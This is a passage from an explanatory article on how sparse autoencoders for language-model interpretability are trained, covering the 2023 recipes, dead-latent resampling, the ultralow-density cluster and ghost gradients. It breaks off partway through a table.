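# Training choices behind sparse autoencoder results in interpretability, and how they came to light

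## Sparse autoencoders and the training recipes published in 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few active hidden units at a time. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will stand for something a person can recognize, such as text in Arabic script or a parenthesis that is about to close. SAEs came into wide use in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, after two papers in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied them to two small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used a smaller model still and far more training data. The reference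 list of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, includes later attempts to use SAEs to make models unlearn knowledge, steer their refusals and train retrieval systems.

The quality of an SAE depends on hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training starts) and on smaller decisions in the code. In May 2023, Anthropic's team wrote in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes, that SAEs were "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters" than older methods for the same job.

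### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through every layer, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this list the residual stream. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and whose hidden units are called neurons. A token's activations are the vector of its values at any of these places, and the place where a researcher reads them is called the site.

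Studying such a vector one neuron at a time often fails. One neuron in the Anthropic team's small model responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (concepts or properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap, features interfere with each other when they are active together. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare enough that the network still benefits from superposition.

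If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. This problem, called sparse dictionary learning, is much older than language models. It is hard because even when the directions are known, one must still work out which of, say, 4,096 features are active from only 512 numbers. This has a definite answer only because so few features are active. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical approximations before settling on the SAE, which they describe as a weak dictionary learning algorithm. They chose it partly because it can handle billions of data points and partly because it is weak. A stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE does about as much computation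 as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### The forward pass and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its hidden units are latents (many sources write "features" or "neurons" for these too), and the number of latents is its width. In the notation of the Anthropic paper, the network computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $f$ the list of latent values. The encoder, made up of the matrix $W_e$ and the bias $b_e$, turns the first into the second. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per latent: the direction which that latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The bias $b_d$ comes off the input and goes back on at the output. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the data:

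$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ is the sparsity coefficient. Many sources call $\lambda$ the L1 coefficient, because the sum of non-negative values is their L1 norm.

For example, suppose an SAE has three latents and its activations have two entries. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder weights are the same three vectors, and the biases are $b_d$ = (1, 1) and $b_e$ = (−1.5, −1.5, −0.2). For the activation $x$ = (2, 3), subtracting $b_d$ leaves (1, 2), whose dot products with the encoder vectors are 1, 2 and 2.2. Adding $b_e$ gives −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and ReLU makes the latent values 0, 0.5 and 2. The decoder computes 0.5 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.1), and adding $b_d$ back gives the reconstruction (2.2, 3.1). This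 is off by 0.2 in one entry and 0.1 in the other, a squared error of 0.05. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025, so the loss is 0.075.

Switching off the second latent and leaving the third unchanged moves the reconstruction to (2.2, 2.6), raises the squared error to 0.20, and lowers the sum of latent values from 2.5 to 2. The change adds 0.15 to the error and takes 0.5$\lambda$ off the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. A larger coefficient leads to fewer active latents and smaller latent values, but a worse reconstruction. Both papers hold the decoder directions at length one, because longer vectors would allow smaller latent values, and so a lower penalty, without changing the reconstruction.

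The value of $\lambda$ means little without the exact form of the loss. Bricken and colleagues print a formula that sums the squared error over the entries of the vector, but explain in a note beneath it that they took the mean over entries while summing the penalty. Taking the mean would halve the error term in the example. With a vector of 512 neurons, it divides the error by 512, so the same $\lambda$ gives the sparsity penalty 512 times as much weight relative to the error.

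Researchers judge an SAE by a few measurements. L0 is the average number of latents active per token; for the single activation above, it is 2. Normalized mean squared error (normalized MSE) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant guess. Loss recovered measures how much of its predictive performance the language model keeps when the SAE's output replaces the activations. A score of 100% matches the untouched model, and 0% usually matches the model with those activations set to zero. If the prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 90%. Zero is a generous baseline, since even substituting the average activation can recover some of the loss. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*,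 recovered 25% that way, compared with 92% using an SAE.

A dead latent is one that has not fired for some set number of tokens. It takes up width and contributes nothing. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 12,500 training steps without firing, or 102.4 million activation vectors at their batch size, while Cunningham and colleagues used the term for latents that never fire across the entire corpus.

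### The Anthropic recipe

The language model in the Anthropic paper was deliberately tiny, with one attention block, one MLP of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, rather than on Anthropic's internal data, to make the experiments easier for others to reproduce. They then ran the model on 40 million passages, kept the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch would mix many passages. Each SAE trained for one million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, using just over 8 billion vectors with no repeats. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072. Most of the close analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents.

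The weights started from the default in the software library PyTorch, Kaiming uniform initialization, which draws each weight at random from a range that narrows as the number of inputs grows. The encoder and decoder were untied, meaning that each had its own weights. The bias $b_d$ started at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. The team began subtracting this bias from the input after tests on synthetic data with a known number of features. With a good method, a plot of error against the information needed to describe the solution turns sharply at the correct dictionary size. When the data had an offset, the plot for SAEs without the input bias lacked this turn.

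The team used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They tried several learning rates (the overall size of each step) and found that lower ones gave a lower loss and more interpretable latents if training ran long enough. Reducing the rate during a run brought no further gain. A refinement in how Adam's updates interact with the unit-length decoder produced "a small but real reduction" in loss. At four points in the run, the team reset dead latents to point at inputs that the SAE was rebuilding badly, which they call resampling.

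The main text of the paper gives more training details than its reputation suggests, including the equations, the shared input and output bias, the optimizer, the amount of data and the range of widths. It also emphasizes the importance of training on far more data than one might expect and of resampling dead latents, which it explains in outline. For readers who want to use the method, it points to an appendix, "Advice for Training Sparse Autoencoders", which gives the batch size, the number of steps, the initialization, the geometric median and the exact resampling steps. The appendix has a paragraph on the comparison of learning rates but does not give the one the team chose. Values of $\lambda$ are in a table of runs linked from the main text.

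### The recipe for the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 512 and 1,024 residual dimensions. Their SAE is simpler. One matrix $M$ serves as encoder and, transposed, as decoder, and the output has no bias:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T} c .$$

The loss is the same, written with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. They tied the weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. Tying also halves the memory, and researchers don't have to choose which of two directions to interpret. They reported that tying did no harm on the residual stream and some harm on MLP activations.

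Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents have similar decoder directions, such as three latents for different kinds of base64 strings (a way of writing binary data as text), their encoder vectors differ more, which keeps one latent from firing on another's inputs. Nanda, using untied weights on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Untied SAEs trained on MLP neurons clearly learn encoder directions that differ from their decoder directions. Neither result is direct evidence about the residual stream, so each of the two papers may have made a reasonable choice for the site it studied.

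The paper's main text and footnotes cover the architecture, the reasons for tying the weights, and the unit-length rule. An appendix describes the training runs, which used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activation vectors. They took under an hour on a single graphics processor. Anthropic trained its SAEs on at least 160 times as many vectors. The sparsity coefficients are in figure captions: 0.00086 for the main residual-stream comparisons and 0.00032 for MLPs. One caption contradicts the appendix by giving ten passes over the data, instead of one to three, for the SAEs in the paper's central comparison of interpretability.

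Another appendix has a subsection on dead latents. When the autoencoders were trained on MLP activations beyond the early layers, so many latents died that fewer live latents than neurons could remain. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, less than half the latents might fire often enough to be scored automatically for interpretability. Using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more of them alive, but the team was still looking for a real fix at the time of writing. The main text mentions the problem only as a limitation near the end, where the team concedes that its pipeline could not reliably learn overcomplete dictionaries, those with more directions than dimensions, in the intermediate MLP layers.

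### Four grades of disclosure

Other researchers learned of the choices in these recipes by different routes, which can be graded by how much effort someone repeating the work needs to find each choice. Anyone who reads the paper will see a choice described in the main text. Readers who already suspect that the details matter will find the ones in an appendix. A choice described in a later post reaches only people who keep following the subject after the paper is out, so anyone who started from the paper alone will have trained without it. To find a choice that appears only in the code, a researcher has to open the right file and recognize that the line is important.

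| Choice | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site | MLP neurons: main text | Mostly residual stream: main text |
| Encoder and decoder | Untied: main text, with reasons in appendix | Tied: main text; untied for MLPs: appendix |
| Output bias | Shared with input: main text; starts at geometric median: appendix | None: main text |
| Training data | 8 billion vectors: main text | 5 to 50 million vectors: appendix |
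| Batch size | 8,192: appendix | Code |
| Initialization | Kaiming uniform: appendix | Code |
| Learning rate | Comparison in appendix; value in a later post | 0.001: appendix |
| Sparsity coefficient | Linked table of runs | Figure captions |
| Dead latents | Resampling: outline in main text, steps in appendix | Problem in appendix, no resampling |

The entry for Anthropic's learning rate comes from an outsider's post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (December 2023), which gives it as 0.001. The post also lists gradual warmup of the learning rate, at the start of training and after each resampling, as a trick missing from Anthropic's paper. In a later update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal where the 2023 paper also appeared, Anthropic gave a rule for rescaling the activations before training, so that a given $\lambda$ means the same thing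 for models of different sizes. The 2023 appendix has no such rule. The update also describes a new way of setting the initial weights and biases, which the team considers important for avoiding dead latents.

The clearest case for the code-only grade is the other paper's batch size. The training appendix does not give one, but the paper links to the code for its experiments, which needs a batch size to run. Baidicoot's *Easy SAE Training* is a simplified, more readable version of that code. Batch size and learning rate are optional settings, and the instructions refer users to the Python file for the defaults. Its worked example uses a batch size of 4,096, but the paper's own runs may have used a different one.

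"Undisclosed" is often too strong a word for what the 2023 papers did, because parts of the record were public and people missed them. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* lists averaging the squared error over the input dimension as a departure from Anthropic's training details, but Anthropic's note below the formula describes the same averaging. It also puts Anthropic's training data at 20 billion tokens, while the main text of Anthropic's paper gives 8 billion. Nanda learned directly from the Anthropic authors that a batch should contain as few tokens as possible from the same passage, but the paper's appendix also describes shuffling for this purpose, with less emphasis.

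Before either paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried SAEs on synthetic data at the company Conjecture. Their code was proprietary, so *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* had to rebuild the experiment, with Sharkey answering questions, and released its own code for others to test and extend. Anthropic was pursuing the same idea in parallel, and Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote in a forum comment on the Conjecture work that its team was concentrating on making the technique and the loss more robust.

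A reproduction by the GitHub user shehper gives some idea of how much an outsider could do with the published Anthropic recipe. In a repository also called *Towards Monosemanticity*, shehper trained a one-layer model of the same dimensions on a different text collection, mostly followed the appendix, and obtained an SAE with 4,096 latents, 93% of them alive. Many had clear meanings, including latents for French and for Japanese. The learning rate (0.0003) and the sparsity coefficient (0.001) were the two values shehper had to find by trial.

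In *reproducing results*, earlier notes on that search, shehper reported the best trade-off at a coefficient of 0.0000003, far below Anthropic's values, and could not explain the gap. Summing or averaging the loss terms differently might explain a gap that large, but the notes do not include the formula. The later code averages the squared error over entries and sums the penalty over latents, as Anthropic did.

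A more serious gap in the Anthropic appendix is the lack of separate evidence for each choice. Bricken and colleagues write that theory and ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, support their changes to the standard autoencoder, but add that "we do not provide rigorous ablation experiments", because they introduced the changes at different stages of the research and the changes can interact. They offer intuition and anecdotes instead, along with a rough order of importance that begins with the input bias and ends with the refinement to Adam. Researchers with enough compute could copy the whole recipe, but anyone who had to cut it down for a smaller budget or a larger model had to rely on that ordering, with almost no numbers.

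## Resampling dead latents

Bricken and colleagues put resampling third in their rough order of importance, after the input bias and the untied weights. Because of the loss function, some latents stop activating during training and then have almost no way to start again. Resampling addresses this problem.

### Why latents die

Before the ReLU, latent $i$ has the value $z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its encoder vector and $b_i$ its encoder bias. With $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the slope of the loss with respect to this value is

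$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

Training lowers $z_i$ whenever the slope is positive. For an active latent, the slope is positive unless the latent's direction accounts for enough of the remaining error $x - \hat{x}$ to outweigh the sparsity penalty. A latent with a useful direction settles where the two terms balance. If the direction is useless, training lowers $z_i$ each time the latent fires, so it fires on fewer and fewer tokens. Once $z_i$ is negative on every input, the slope is zero everywhere and the latent's encoder weights stop changing. Its decoder direction also stops changing, because the gradient for that direction is proportional to the latent's value, which is now zero.

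In an extreme case that Nanda saw, the first few SAEs failed because the sparsity coefficient was too high and almost every latent died. Bricken and colleagues list other conditions that cause more latents to die: a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, too many tokens from the same passage, repeated passes over the data, and very long training. The choice of optimizer also affects how many latents die.

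Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the starting value of a latent into a constant part, $w_i \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation, and a part that varies with the input. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts 10 below zero, and no input can lift it. The severity of the problem depends on $\gamma$, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For an SAE whose biases start at zero, they derive the share of latents that a ReLU silences from the start,

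$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 when one checks 100,000 inputs. This gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, with a ceiling of 50%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the measured share was 0.82.

Dead latents were a bigger problem for models of proteins, genomes and images than for language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tried. In 2023, Anthropic initialized $b_d$ at the geometric median of the activations, which removes most of their constant part, so the dead latents in its SAEs mainly died during training.

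Latents also die in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input, so a latent can have positive values and still never be among those kept. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to the vectors that a medical search system uses, trained 9,216 latents on embeddings from Google's Gemini and found 29% dead at $k = 64$ and 4% at $k = 256$. The share can be much higher in larger SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found 61%, 83% and 78% at three layers of the open model Qwen3-8B after turning off the loss term that revives dead latents.

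### The 2023 procedure

Bricken and colleagues give their resampling method as six steps.

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. The long window protects latents for rare features from a reset they do not need. Because the checks are 25,000 steps apart, a newly reset latent also gets 12,500 steps to settle before its silence counts against it.
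2. Compute the current loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs, the equivalent of 100 training batches. A single batch might contain few examples of whatever the SAE is missing.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is then nine times as likely to come up. This favors inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly, while the random draw keeps the resets from all landing on the same few outliers.
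4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction. The latent now has something to contribute on at least one kind of input, and it still obeys the unit-length rule.
5. Point the encoder vector the same way, with a length of 0.2 times the average for living latents, and set the encoder bias to zero. The old bias might have kept the latent silent whatever its new direction. The short encoder vector prevents the opposite problem: where a vector of average length would produce a value of 10, the reset latent produces 2, so it disturbs the existing reconstruction much less.
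6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that changed. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and these are wrong once someone edits the weights by hand, as AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method*, a page of software documentation, explains. After 12,500 silent steps at Adam's usual settings, the averages will have decayed almost to zero anyway, so the reset matters more in versions with a shorter window.

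All four checks happen in the first 100,000 steps of a one-million-step run. The run has no mechanism for reviving latents after that, so a latent that dies later normally stays dead.

The zero bias in the fifth step is a compromise. Bricken and colleagues wanted a reset latent to fire weakly and only on inputs similar to the one that seeded it, but a latent with zero bias fires on any input whose dot product with its encoder vector is even slightly positive. In *A quick SAE implementation*, the notes to a public codebase, Arthur Conmy asked whether zero was the right choice, since it seemed to cause so many firings, but added that changing it had not looked promising.

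Later versions keep the same outline but change the details. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws inputs uniformly rather than by loss, points each dead latent at the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and sets the latent's encoder vector to a fixed length of 0.1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which restricts each latent to a subset of the activation's entries, takes the input with the largest remaining error in the current batch. Seeding with the error makes sense because the whole input includes parts that other latents already explain.

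Bricken and colleagues report that their procedure led to a lower total loss and a larger number of probably interpretable latents than either no resampling or giving dead latents new random weights. They give no figures for either comparison.

### What counts as dead

At 102.4 million activation vectors, the 2023 detection window is long. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, which Bricken and colleagues call its density, and the firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent through a window of $N$ tokens is

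$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent with a density of one in ten million fires about ten times, on average, in 102.4 million tokens. The chance that it never fires is roughly 1 in 28,000, so it almost always counts as alive.

Later work used much shorter windows. In its January 2024 update, Anthropic treated a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. Its April 2024 update used 10 million, as does *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The formula gives the following chances that a latent counts as dead at a single check:

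| Density of the latent | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 102.4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 14% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 90% | 36% |

Suppose that 60% of an SAE's latents have a density of one in ten million and the rest fire often. About 49% of its latents would count as dead under the shortest window, 22% under the middle one and none under the longest. A reported death rate is therefore hard to interpret without the window, and a low rate is more impressive when the window is short.

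Papers also differ in how they define a dead latent. *Explanations that Transfer* counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the training texts or queries, so the rate depends on how many of them there are. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* resets any latent that fires fewer than five times in the measurement window, which includes some that are only rare. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses a window of one million samples, and many of the latents it labels dead still fire occasionally.

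### The ultralow-density cluster

Many latents turned out to be almost dead. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of the latents in one of their wider SAEs on a logarithmic scale, they saw two humps, one near $10^{-5}$ and another near $10^{-7}$. Almost all latents in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none were in the other, which they called the ultralow density cluster. They suspected that this cluster was a product of SAE training rather than a property of the language model. More of its latents died with longer training, and they warned that counting only dead latents would miss the ones that still fired very rarely.

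Nanda found the cluster again in an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens from a different one-layer model. No latent was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda counted 4% dead and 7% ultralow latents in Anthropic's main SAE. Removing the cluster from his own SAE lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

For 97.5% of the latents in the cluster, the encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, so thousands of latents responded to nearly the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together, but their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, learned nearly the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but could not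 find a meaning for it in the texts that activated it most. A new SAE, forced to keep its weights perpendicular to that direction, formed another cluster along a different direction.

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that these latents were still dying. Since a latent's weights change only when it fires, it dies more slowly as it fires less. And if training pushes every dying latent toward the direction that makes it fire least, they should all converge on the same direction. Blocking that direction would make them converge on the next best one, as in Nanda's experiment. The commenter predicted that the latents would fire less and less often, without leveling off.

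Nanda's own run fits that prediction poorly. About once per 120 million tokens, Nanda gave new random weights to every latent with a density below $10^{-5}$. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents began to fire more often, until they crossed the threshold and were no longer reset. Their densities were still rising near the end of training. The run also had a bug that let the decoder vectors depart from length one, so it is weak evidence either way.

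In a February 2024 note, Templeton, Batson and Henighan of Anthropic identified the shared direction. The cluster's latents put almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons, which are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons but also large weights on others. The researchers think that the cluster's latents never found a useful decoder direction, so each firing produced a gradient that pushed them down, and their weights on all the other neurons shrank toward zero.

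The weights on the weakly active neurons persist because of the input bias. Suppose such a neuron is nearly always close to 0 and its entry in $b_d$ is 0.1. After $b_d$ is subtracted, the encoder receives about −0.1 on nearly every token, so a weight of 0.5 on that neuron adds about −0.05 to the latent's value and acts as a second negative bias. Gradients that push a latent down lower the actual bias and also increase such weights, in the same pattern for every failing latent regardless of its random initialization. That would explain why Nanda saw the same direction twice even though it isn't a feature of the text.

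On this account, the cluster is a visible stage in how the sparsity penalty ordinarily kills latents. The February note reports that experiments on larger models confirmed some of the account's implications, but it is an informal update without measurements. The cluster also does not appear in every SAE, since those Nanda trained with the same settings on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model had truly dead latents and few ultralow ones.

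The practical difficulty in resampling is choosing the threshold. The 2023 rule misses the cluster because its latents still fire occasionally. Nanda's density cutoff catches them but, as Nanda acknowledged, also prevents the SAE from learning any real feature that is equally rare.

### Conmy's comparison

Nanda suggested that the random weights used in the resets might explain why the cluster was so much larger than Anthropic's. Conmy compared the two kinds of reset in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, using the one-layer model from Nanda's replication. Conmy trained SAEs with up to 131,000 latents on batches of 4,096 vectors, with a learning rate of 0.0012 and sparsity coefficients of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016, and did not initialize $b_d$ at the geometric median. Conmy resampled at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, choosing the poorly reconstructed inputs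 slightly differently to save memory.

In almost every run, loss recovered jumped at the resampling points. L0 also rose sharply because the reset latents started firing, but it soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level. At a width of 131,000, reinitializing with random weights was clearly worse, because it lowered L0 a little but lowered loss recovered a lot. Conmy ranked resampling second in importance, after SAE width.

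The difference probably arises because a random direction in a space of 2,048 neurons is nearly perpendicular to most of the SAE's remaining reconstruction error. A latent initialized in such a direction reduces the error little when it fires, and the sparsity penalty soon pushes its activation back down. A latent initialized in the direction of an input that the SAE reconstructs poorly can reduce the error from its first firing.

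The comparison is informal. Conmy stopped many runs early, most after about 245 million tokens, and a run of 60,000 steps has passed only the first two resampling points. The scores come from a small test set, and the plots in the post don't include repeated runs with different random seeds. Most runs also used learning-rate warmup after each resampling, which could account for part of the jumps. But the runs without warmup still beat plain reinitialization, so the choice of inputs and weights appears to matter even without warmup. Conmy measured only L0 and loss recovered, and did not check whether the revived latents were interpretable.

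*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) provides some outside support for resampling. It mainly follows Conmy's implementation on small models trained by another group, and its training curves show that resampling generally raises the recovery score. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from Google DeepMind, adopts most of the Anthropic procedure, with warmup after each resampling.

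### What resampling costs

Each resampling event changes many weights at once. Even with the short encoder vectors, Bricken and colleagues saw the loss spike, and when they resampled too often, training diverged. The SAE needs time between events to adjust to its new latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* includes a safeguard that switches resampling off when more than 80% of the latents are dead.

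Resampling makes training longer because the loss has to level off after each event. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a post on a set of public SAEs, describes runs with about 50,000 latents, 1 billion tokens and three resampling events. Each run took around 20 hours and cost about $10 on a single graphics processor. After switching to ghost gradients, Anthropic's successor to resampling, the team needed only 300 million tokens, partly because it no longer had to wait for the loss to level off. A correction to the post adds that using fewer latents can also reduce the number that die, so not all of the improvement came from ghost gradients.

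Width was the larger problem. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that the share of dead latents grows with the size of the SAE, and that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling. By April, after the team had changed the initialization, the loss and several other settings, less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, measured over the 10-million-token window. The team stopped resampling because it saw no further reduction in loss from it. This is consistent with Conmy's result, because reviving dead latents can make little difference in an SAE that has almost none. The team left open whether resetting latents that are alive but contribute little would still help.

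## Ghost gradients and why they were dropped

Resampling edits the weights of dead latents a few times per run and disturbs the SAE each time. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic described a replacement that adds a loss term to give dead latents a gradient on every training step. They called the method ghost grads, and many later sources write ghost gradients. In their experiments, it left very few dead latents, often none, and the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of living latents. Two months later, the team no longer saw a meaningful benefit from it.

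### The extra forward pass

The method runs the SAE a second time on each input, using only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Let $D$ be the set of these dead latents, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ its pre-activation (the value before the ReLU).

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and the reconstruction loss $\lVert e \rVert^2$.
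2. Give each dead latent the value $g_i = \exp(z_i)$ instead of the zero that the ReLU would produce, and compute their joint output, $u = \sum_{i \in D} g_i d_i$.
3. Scale this output to half the length of the error: $\hat{e} = s\,u$, with $s = \lVert e \rVert / (2 \lVert u \rVert)$. Treat $s$ as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Compute the ghost error, $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$.
5. Multiply the ghost error by a factor $c$ that makes it equal to the reconstruction loss, and add the result to the total loss. Treat $c$ as a constant too.

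With $s$ and $c$ fixed, and ignoring any effect through $e$, the slope of the ghost loss for a dead latent is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i} = -2c \; (s\,g_i) \; d_i \cdot (e - \hat{e}).$$

Suppose the remaining error is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the only dead latent has a pre-activation of −2 and the decoder direction (0, 1). Its ghost value is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Scaling the output to half the length of the error gives (0, 2.5), which leaves (3, 1.5) unexplained, so the ghost error is 11.25. The reconstruction loss is 25, so $c$ is 25/11.25, or about 2.2. The slope of the scaled ghost error with respect to the pre-activation is about −17, so training raises the pre-activation. Training also moves the decoder direction toward (3, 1.5), and therefore closer to the direction of the error.

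Ghost gradients use an exponential because the ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative input. The exponential and its slope are positive everywhere, so a dead latent always receives a gradient, and its output can grow only if its pre-activation rises.

The half-length target determines which latents rise. If a single dead latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the error, then $d_i \cdot (e - \hat{e})$ equals $\lVert e \rVert(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})$. This is positive when $\theta$ is below 60 degrees, and in the example $\theta$ is 37 degrees. With a full-length target, the factor in parentheses would be $\cos\theta - 1$, which is never positive, so training could never raise the latent. Training at first pushes down a latent perpendicular to the error, while turning its decoder direction toward the error. The latent can start to rise only once the angle falls below 60 degrees.

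The method requires both scale factors to be treated as constants when computing gradients. If gradients passed through $s$, any increase in the single latent's value would shrink $s$ by the same proportion, so the scaled output would stay at (0, 2.5) and the slope would be zero. If they passed through $c$, the ghost error in its denominator would cancel the ghost error it multiplies. Jermyn and Templeton mention only the reconstruction loss as a constant at that step, so following their wording literally could produce a loss term that does nothing. Even in a correct implementation, the ghost loss always equals the reconstruction loss, so plotting it does not show whether the method is working.

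When many latents are dead, the exponential gives much larger gradients to those with pre-activations just below zero. A pre-activation of −2 gives a value about 3,000 times as large as a pre-activation of −10, and the gradient is larger by the same factor. This may partly explain why Simon and colleagues found that methods of this kind help on some models but fail on those where the most latents die, since many latents in those models start far below zero.

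### A bug that lowered the loss

In February 2024, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported a bug in the team's code that marked every latent as dead for the first $K$ steps of training, so the ghost loss acted on all of them. Training loss was higher after the team fixed the bug. This comparison counted only the reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty, so the ghost term's own value could not account for the difference.

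Conerly also narrowed the original claim, reporting that ghost gradients had brought a big improvement on one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team did not think it understood well why or when the method helped, and expected that better versions existed.

In April 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan offered an explanation for the bug's effect in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Rajamanoharan had trained SAEs on models ranging from a one-layer transformer to Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The original ghost gradients kept latents alive and gave better results than training with no revival method. But at a given L0, SAEs trained with them usually recovered less of the language model's performance than SAEs trained with resampling.

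Rajamanoharan then differentiated the ghost loss and noticed that each dead latent's gradient grows as the number of dead latents falls. In the slope formula above, $s\,g_i$ is the length of latent $i$'s contribution to the scaled output. The scaled output is always half as long as the error, so the dead latents share a fixed amount, and each gets more when fewer are dead. A single dead latent in a wide SAE can receive a gradient orders of magnitude larger than it would if a sizable fraction of the latents were dead. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why the gradient needed to revive one latent should depend on how many others are dead.

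The remedy is to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. Take an SAE with 10,000 latents and an error of length 5, so that the scaled output has length 2.5. If all the latents marked as dead have the same pre-activation and point the same way, they contribute equally:

| Latents marked as dead | Contribution of each | Dead fraction | Contribution × dead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
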